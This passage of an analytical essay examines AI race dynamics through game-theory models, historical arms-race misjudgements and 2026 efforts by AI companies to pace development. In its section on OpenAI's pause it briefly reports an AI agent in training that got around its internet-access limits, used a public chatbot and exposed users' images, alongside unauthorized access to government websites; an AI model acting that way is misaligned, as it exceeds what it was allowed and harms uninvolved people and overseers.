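Stafford and colleagues' draft assumes that states always know each other's true capability, so it doesn't show what happens when one overestimates the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Stafford and others, say that a state that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in its own and raise the risk above what it would be with complete information.

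The formula from Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose that enmity is 1 and a developer is really 0.6 ahead.

| The leader thinks it is ahead by | Safety it chooses | What happens | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.6 | The leader wins | 40% |
| 0.2 (overrates its rival) | 0.2 | The leader wins | 80% |
| 0.9 (underrates its rival) | 0.9 | A rival that sees this overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.3 | About 70% |

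Overrating the rival doubles the risk for no benefit, while underrating it lets a reckless system win.

Exaggerated fear of a rival doesn't always make a developer reckless. By the logic of Stafford and colleagues' draft, a developer may take more risks if it wrongly thinks it is slightly behind, but may give up if it wrongly thinks it is hopelessly behind.

### Intentions and care

All three models are mostly about capability. Every developer wants to win and knows how much the others mind losing. In the first two, somebody always builds the technology, so a developer can't discover that its rival was never trying to. These models therefore can't represent an imagined race, or one that starts from a small doubt about what the other side wants, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

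These models also don't help much in understanding what happens when a developer misjudges how careful its rival is. They assume that a developer can work out its rival's level of care from capabilities and enmity, so no rival is unusually reckless or responsible. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state becomes less careful when its rival minds less. The researchers suggest that autocracies might mind less than democracies, partly because democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war, but this is indirect evidence about how either would treat AI.

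Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, deal with intention more directly. Two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until they stop, and they can't start again. Each sees only after a delay that the other has stopped, and each thinks there is some chance that the other is a type that never will. The outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other to be rational:

- If trust is low, both race until there is a disaster.
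- If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race until there is a disaster.
- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Greater transparency can make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer. When trust is intermediate and firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that waits for its rival to stop may have to wait a long time while the danger grows, so it may prefer to stop first. If firms learn somewhat faster, waiting adds less danger, and each firm wants the other to stop first. The equilibrium in which both stop immediately then disappears. It returns only when firms learn so quickly that one can stop and expect its rival to follow almost at once.

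In this model, transparency means seeing what a rival does. A test score doesn't provide that, because a developer could know exactly how good its rival's current AI system was without knowing whether the rival had stopped training a better one.

### What a developer should want to learn

A developer should most want information that could make it safe to slow down, such as whether a rival is far behind. A rough answer is enough. If the gap is small, a developer that measures it precisely mainly learns how many precautions it must give up to stay ahead. Unfortunately, a developer that checks whether its rival is far behind may learn that the rival is close.

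Evidence that a rival is careful is often more useful, because it can make losing the race less frightening and can trigger conditional promises to delay, such as Anthropic's. But a developer that instead confirms its rival is reckless has a stronger reason to hurry.

A developer should also want to know whether its rival would slow down if it saw others slow down, and what the rival believes about the developer. A laggard that thinks the leader is reckless or means to dominate it has more reason to take risks. The leader may therefore make the race safer by publishing evidence of its own precautions than by collecting more evidence about the laggard's models.

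#### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, show how capable a rival's models are but almost nothing about its intentions or how careful it is. A large gap in scores can reassure the leader, but close scores, like those of the best American and Chinese models, bring developers closer to the situation that Armstrong and colleagues found so dangerous, in which each knows that the other is right behind it.

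The scores can also mislead, as they can about China, because they don't show how much computing power each developer has. A developer that assumes a small gap in scores means a small gap in the race could make the leader's mistake in the second row of the table above.

#### Secret internal models

Each developer can see its own unreleased models but only its rivals' public ones. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and each has an internal model six months ahead of what it has released. If one developer compares its internal model with its rival's public model, it will think it is six months ahead. If it guesses that the rival is hiding a year of progress, it will think it is six months behind. Secrecy can therefore make a developer complacent or afraid, depending on what it assumes about its rival's hidden progress.

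Secrecy can prevent a race if rivals never learn they have something to fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. This is weak evidence about AI, because South Africa's neighbors may not have been able to build such weapons anyway, and the leading AI developers already know they have serious competitors.

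Hidden progress also makes mutual restraint harder, because cheating is more attractive when rivals are slow to notice, as in the RAND model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms keep holding back only if the delay before they see that progress is short enough. If the danger is great enough, they can keep holding back however long the delay, because racing would put a firm's own profits at risk even if nobody noticed.

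#### Leaks and warnings

Leaks can reveal some of what rivals keep secret, but they are a biased sample. A rumor of a breakthrough is more interesting than a rumor of a failed experiment, so a developer that relies on rumors will probably overestimate its rivals. Rumors can also change a developer's plans quickly. Ding (2026) reports in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI began a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

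A leak of the technology itself can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how capable the laggard already is. If a laggard with no hope of winning steals a model or copies a method, it may become the capable, hostile laggard that Stafford and colleagues worry about. If the laggard was already capable enough to gamble on safety, the leak may instead let it catch up and become more careful.

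Safety warnings also reveal progress, because a developer has to build a model before it can find a dangerous ability in it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to the need to fix those flaws, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could do. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own program for giving security experts access to its models, but Ding says public records can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule.

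In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a danger decides whether to publish the evidence, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Suppose that 60% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and that a rival prefers to speed up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 40%. With one set of invented payoffs, advanced laboratories publish 8% of the time and the others 18%. A warning then leaves the rival exactly 40% sure that the laboratory is advanced, so it has no preference either way, and it speeds up after half of all warnings.

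If a government doubled the laboratories' reward for publishing, both would publish twice as often, which would double the number of warnings. The rival would speed up after every warning instead of half of them, so it would speed up four times as often. Someone who looked only at how advanced the publishing laboratories were would see no change.

Ding shows that if a laboratory's only reason to publish is to make an accident less likely, its warnings reduce the risk overall, even though they sometimes make a rival hurry, because it would not choose to publish warnings that didn't. This result can fail once outside rewards give laboratories another reason to publish. Ding also finds that if laboratories can report some dangers through a confidential channel as well, rivals speed up less often after each public warning.

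## What past weapons races show about mistaken fears

Formal models can show what happens when a developer overestimates its rival, but not why it would make that mistake or how long the mistake would last. Past weapons programs offer some evidence on both questions, because historians can now compare what governments believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two such programs as a warning to people who work on AGI. In both, gifted and well-meaning experts urged the United States to hurry because they believed a totalitarian enemy was ahead, but the enemy had decided against a crash program. Two other cases, which the essay mentions only briefly, fit the warning less well. American officials expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing a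 treaty against them.

### The German atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In late 1938, German chemists split the uranium atom. In August 1939, Szilárd drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Szilárd therefore had good evidence of what German scientists could do and a little evidence of what their government intended.

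By 1942 the Americans were much surer that a bomb would work, but they had learned little about Germany's bomb program. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German program. He assumed the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had reached the same conclusions.

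The Germans understood the possibilities about equally well, but that same month they decided not to attempt a full weapons program. According to Belfield, they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Wellerstein adds that they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Each side judged the other by its own view of whether a bomb was feasible, so the Americans, who thought it was, expected a German bomb, and the Germans, who thought it was not, expected no American one.

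Evidence of the American mistake built up during 1943. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, and they found it suspiciously easy to follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. By the end of the year they had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But while any real doubt remained, he wrote, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

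Samuel Goudsmit reached the same conclusion as the British in November 1944. He was the scientific head of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to search laboratories and question scientists. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies learned only shortly before Germany surrendered that there was no threat. In Wellerstein's account, their confidence rose gradually, and by June 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany in the past tense. If Wellerstein is right, the Americans could have treated a German bomb as very unlikely, though not impossible, for more than a year.

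The project went on, and its target shifted to Japan, which had no serious atomic program. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left in late 1944 because he no longer saw a reason to be there, the only scientist to do so. Belfield, citing Daniel Ellsberg, says that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. A reader of Belfield's essay replied that the other scientists had the same information anyway.

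Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify spending 0.4% of a year's GDP on them in peacetime. But most of that acceleration did not come from ignoring new evidence. The Americans committed to producing a bomb in 1942, when their fear was reasonable, and had built most of the plants by the time Goudsmit reported. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin.

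### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces this error to an earlier one about bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

In July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many, and the 1956 national intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed that the tail numbers ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, which suggested that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed.

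The analysts dropped the bomber forecast only after the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. A new estimate in November predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan says no solid evidence supported this figure, and that Air Force intelligence had essentially reused its old bomber number for missiles. That number had come from American calculations of how many bombers the Soviet Union would need to hit its presumed targets, so the missile estimate was based on a belief about what the Soviet Union wanted.

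The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The table compares American forecasts from early 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established.

| Middle of | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
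| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

There were already signs that the Soviet missile program might be smaller than feared. An expert panel had expected the Soviet Union to conduct 30 to 40 test flights by mid-1959, but the Soviets had conducted only 25 by August. In April 1960, a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range. A CIA analyst calculated that a large program would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any trace of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

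A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a scattered force than against one kept in a single place. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance of a large Soviet force, and clear photographs of half the likely areas show nothing. If the whole force would be at one site, the chance falls only to 33%. If it would be spread over ten independently chosen sites, the search had only about a 0.1% chance of missing them all, so the analyst should give up the idea. The Air Force believed in a large, widely scattered force, the hardest kind to miss. But in early 1960 American spy planes had still not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

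The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights together. The next spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, called the missile gap a hoax. In September 1961 a secret estimate later published by the U.S. State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50.

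#### What Ellsberg concluded

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a nuclear strategist at RAND in 1961. In Truthdig's interview *Daniel Ellsberg*, he recalls hearing in the Pentagon that September that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs. Belfield places this finding in the June 1961 estimate, but that document gave a range of 50 to 100. The Army and Navy dissented, putting the number at "a few". Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues had called those two services treasonous for their low figures.

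Ellsberg decided that the number undermined his whole view of the Soviet Union. He reasoned that a government bent on world conquest would have built many more missiles while it had the chance. The September estimate gave a less comforting explanation, which was that Soviet leaders had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and were waiting for a better one, but still wanted several hundred launchers. It also put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe.

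Later events support this more cautious reading. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasters in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers. The four missiles it had in 1961 were strong evidence that no surprise attack was coming soon, but analysts could infer little from them about what the Soviet Union would want ten years later.

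#### The build-up that went ahead

The United States later built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Ellsberg says that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could justify only about 400, but thought Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. One of President John Kennedy's economic advisers also liked the program because the government could expand it to fight a recession. Officials who studied what the new estimate meant for American forces asked whether the United States had enough missiles, but never whether it might have too many, according to Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the study.

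The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Some of them apparently expected the United States to be far enough ahead by late 1963 for a first strike to succeed. At that time, Soviet planners had more reason to fear American missiles than Americans had to fear Soviet ones.

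Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years, though this is hard to verify. The United States had tried to launch its first ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union succeeded, so it was going to build some missiles anyway. Fear probably affected how many it built and how fast. But fear cannot have been the only cause, because the build-up continued after the evidence no longer supported a missile gap.

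### The Soviet atomic bomb

American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have one in mid-1953, but it tested its first on August 29, 1949. The CIA did not know how much Soviet spies had learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. A few months after the test, President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

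The Soviet Union was right to believe that the United States was building a bomb. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a program. Spies confirmed his suspicion. The Soviet effort remained small during the war, then became a crash program after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

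Belfield's first lesson is to make sure that you are really in a race before you join it. Accurate information can prevent an imagined race, but a Soviet official who followed this advice would have joined, because the evidence showed that the race was real.

The secrecy that alerted Flyorov was partly the idea of Szilárd, who had urged physicists to keep their fission research from Germany. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that Katja Grace found his campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best. Citing the espionage, Toby Ord argued that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, so rivals would stay close behind and the project would have little time for safety research at the end. This is a serious problem for anyone who seeks a lead in order to have that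 time.

The mistake about Germany did further harm by helping to start a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. The United States raced against a country that was not trying to build a bomb, and in doing so gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build one and much of the design. The Soviet Union would probably have developed nuclear weapons eventually, but Belfield credits espionage with letting it catch up within four years of the war.

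### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its program into the largest in history, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The convention provided for no inspections, so other members had little to rely on except Soviet promises.

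Soviet officials also misjudged the Americans. Belfield writes that they thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat. In fact, it had closed its weapons program and converted part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. Nixon had announced his decision publicly, but Soviet officials could not easily tell whether the closure was real. They seem to have reasoned much as Compton did, by asking what they would do in the other side's place.

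It is unclear how much this suspicion mattered. Belfield says it caused the cheating at least in part. In a reply to a reader, he adds that military and industrial groups with a stake in the program lobbied for its growth. Such groups would have found an American threat useful whether or not they believed in it.

Outsiders got a strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons program in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program in 1992.

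The United States did not go back to making biological weapons. Its trust was misplaced, but holding back alone in this trust dilemma did it little harm, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and Nixon's government had seen little military use for biological ones. A developer that wrongly trusted a rival over AGI could lose much more if that rival gained lasting dominance.

### Why the errors lasted

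The table shows what each side got wrong and how long it took to find firm evidence of the truth.

| Error | What was wrong | Time until firm evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American fear of a German bomb | Germany's intention | Nearly three years, from June 1942 to spring 1945 |
| American fear of a missile gap | Soviet capability, guessed from supposed intention | Nearly four years, from November 1957 to September 1961 |
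| American confidence about the Soviet bomb | Soviet capability | Until the test in August 1949 |
| American trust in the 1972 convention | Soviet intention | About 17 years |
| Soviet suspicion of a secret American program | American intention | Unclear |

Misplaced trust lasted longer than either of the American fears, so these cases do not show that fear is especially hard to correct. The cases were also not chosen at random. A reader of Belfield's essay objected that he drew his lessons from two overestimates and barely discussed underestimates. Belfield replied that he wanted to give people a memorable example of what can go wrong, not to show which error is more common.

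#### Secrecy

Soviet secrecy allowed Khrushchev to bluff, and many experts didn't learn he was bluffing because the United States classified its satellite program above Top Secret. Only a handful of people at RAND had access, and Ellsberg could not tell his colleagues there what he had heard without putting everyone's access at risk.

The new estimate was classified, which Belfield argues helped to keep the myth alive, but its main finding soon became public. According to Bird and Bird's collection, the columnist Joseph Alsop published it in *The Washington Post* four days after the estimate appeared. In October a senior defense official, Roswell Gilpatric, revealed in a speech that the United States knew there was no gap. The build-up went ahead after these disclosures, so secrecy cannot explain it.

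Leaks had also helped to create the scare. In 1958, Senator Stuart Symington, who was planning to run for president, heard that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. His source was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Symington and Lanphier took the accusation to the CIA's director, but the agency's lower count was based on monitoring the tests.

#### Institutions that gained from the fear

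The Air Force consistently gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. It stood to gain from them, because a large Soviet force would have justified a large American one, and the Air Force would have controlled most of it. But the Army and Navy also had a stake in the forecasts, since funding for Air Force missiles left less for them. Their low forecasts came closest to the truth. An analyst who knew only what each service wanted could not have worked out whose forecasts were most accurate.

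Competition between institutions helped correct both missile-age errors. The CIA economists who studied the tail numbers wanted a larger role in military intelligence, and challenging the Air Force was a good way to get one. But they shared the Air Force's assumption that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy the United States, so they corrected the number of bombers without questioning why the Air Force had expected so many.

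Many people also believed in the gap without gaining much from it. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND, and he and a colleague did not join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of mission among people who work on AI risk. Such sincerity makes people work hard on a problem, but it may also make them slow to ask whether it is real.

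#### Worst-case reasoning

Groves could have thought a German bomb unlikely and still found the possibility too terrible to ignore. That reasoning could be sound, because even a 2% chance of Hitler getting the bomb first might have justified a great deal of effort.

But the same reasoning has to include the dangers of one's own program, such as the risk that the American bomb would make a later nuclear war more likely or help Stalin get a bomb sooner. Groves considered only the risk of stopping, so by his standard nothing short of Germany's defeat could justify it.

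#### Failure to stop

Both American programs gained new purposes as their original one weakened. The atomic project could help defeat Japan, and the Minuteman program had supporters in Congress and the Air Force. In a reply to a reader, Belfield suggests that stopping a crash program is probably harder than not starting one.

He therefore advises people to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. Following this rule in 1941 would have been a gamble, because the Americans could not have been highly confident about Germany either way, and the Germans had not yet made their decision. Another reader similarly objected that the scientists were right to act given their uncertainty. A better rule for such cases might be to start on weaker evidence but decide in advance what discovery would end the program. Under that rule, the British report of 1943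 would have forced a decision about whether to continue, rather than prompting a request for more proof.

### Companies that publish their products

AI companies reveal far more than the weapons programs did. American analysts forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles without ever having seen one. An American AI developer can test its rivals' models on the day they come out, and can download many of the Chinese ones. It is therefore unlikely to overrate released models by anything like a factor of 35, but it could still be badly wrong about its rivals' unreleased models or computing power.

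Weapons factories are better evidence of intention than AI products are, because a government that builds ICBM launchers wants ICBMs, while a company that builds a large data center may want AGI, more customers or both. Hatz notes that scholars tend to agree AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is useful throughout the economy. The German case resembles the dispute over China more than the missile gap does. Germany in 1942 clearly had capable scientists, as China does today, and the question in both cases is whether the rival is trying to build what others fear.

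Commercial products also make AI development harder to stop. The Manhattan Project needed a new target once Germany was out of the race, but an AI company that learned its most feared rival was not trying to build AGI would still have customers who wanted better models.

These cases provide little evidence about the third belief, how careful a rival will be. Szilárd feared what Hitler would do with a working bomb, not that the bomb would be badly made. The closest example is Sverdlovsk, where a secret weapons program accidentally killed people in its own country.

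Belfield's last lesson is that scientists have more power over such programs than they realize, because governments cannot run them without expert help. AI developers similarly depend on a small number of researchers. Those researchers can resign more easily than Rotblat could, but a resignation does not always slow the race. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a competing AI developer.

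## Would a rival slow down too, and could anyone check?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and push progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so.

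The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people who set the pace of AI development were blaming that pace on competition. If competition was the real reason, they should slow down once their rivals offer to do the same, but such offers should make little difference if they were hurrying for revenue or prestige. Events in the following months were an imperfect test of this.

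John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. In a trust dilemma, each side must trust the other and believe that the other trusts it, and a public list of signatories from several companies helps create that belief.

### Offers to slow down

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of AI agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers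 much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts lasting access, similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
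- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), which didn't commit his company to anything.

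A rival's public support for slowing down is weak evidence that it would. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, even a state that is certain to arm sends a friendly message, and a company that intended to keep racing could also praise restraint. A promise to let evaluators in is better evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would want to keep them out.

The American government's position was less clear. Grech reports that President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China, and on September 14 called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were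 due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines cover how companies check their work and don't limit how fast they develop AI, but an auditor who already has access could later check a promise to slow down.

#### The antitrust suit

A company that sincerely wants to slow down with its rivals may also fear an antitrust lawsuit. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

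Before the suit, Lawfare published an article arguing that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI laboratories from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The article quotes a leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a promise to follow, so if every company made it, they could all keep going while each waited for another to stop. Such promises are still useful because they make it less risky to stop first.

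A company can reasonably cite antitrust law when it refuses to make joint promises with its rivals, but the law is a poor excuse for not slowing down alone, which requires no agreement. If a company stops but announces that it will start again unless its competitors stop too, a court might see the announcement as an invitation to collude, so lawyers could object more to this conditional pause than to an unconditional one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

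#### The hotline with China

Amodei welcomed steps that the White House took during a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If a Chinese model broke into an American company's servers by accident, a call could keep officials from mistaking the break-in for an attack. Each government would also learn something from honest reports about how careful the other was.

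But each government decides what to report over the hotline, so neither can use it to check whether the other has slowed down. The hotline is more useful for correcting mistaken beliefs about accidents than for easing fears about the race.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have changed

On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other. Both companies also disclosed that they had held back some of their work. The table separates what they had done by early December from what they had promised or proposed.

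| Company | Already done | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Started work with embedded evaluators; put off pretraining its next model; published its record of pretraining progress | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones; a law with speed limits |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; published its own record of pretraining progress | Evaluators with employee-like access; shared limits on how far AI may surpass people |

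In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining why Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

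By those figures, six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. So Anthropic mainly risked its lead over other American companies. But it may have lost less than six weeks, because it could keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

OpenAI's September pause followed several accidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch. In one, an AI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorized access to government websites. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the company had pressing reasons of its own to stop, so the pause is weak evidence of whether it would stop because a rival had.

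Neither company made the length of its pause depend on what others did. Their pauses showed that a developer can accept some delay without a promise from its rivals, which is evidence against the claim that competition leaves it no choice. But the delays lasted weeks, and a company that could accept those might still be unable to accept a delay of a year.

If fear of rivals had been the only obstacle, one might have expected companies to slow down more after so much public agreement. But a company that feared its rivals could say it had no way to check what they were doing. That excuse will weaken once several companies have embedded evaluators. If the companies can then confirm one another's restraint and still do not slow down, fear of American rivals was probably not what kept them going.

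#### The proposal for capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards partly so that more careful companies would not fall behind. But as 凤凰网 notes, they did not explain who would enforce the limits, and they gave government no role.

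OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested a way to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, so developers should compare how well their models predict it. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3. Lower values on either scale mean better predictions.

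Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory could adopt common limits on its own and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. He published OpenAI's own measurements on November 22, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that some observers said OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Twelve days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic's chief science officer published the corresponding figures for its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described this as responding in kind.

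This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's sacrifice. But it was much easier to match than a halt in training, because publishing a graph doesn't delay a model.

Kaplan offered to work with other laboratories but doubted that loss would make a good limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers could also manipulate the measure, and a limit on pretraining would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

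Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a wide uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take up to about two years. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to those companies, especially if they worked harder on everything else under a cap.

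### The dispute over stopping alone

The writer Scott Alexander started a wider argument that autumn with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that SURA's supporters think AI companies worried about the danger should stop even if others carry on, worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI even if China does not.

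Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it probably won't happen and wants the more careful companies to be ready for Plan C, which covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarizes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his summary, these companies would first build as large a lead as they could. Just before AI became truly dangerous, they would pause together to work on safety, then release their system at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

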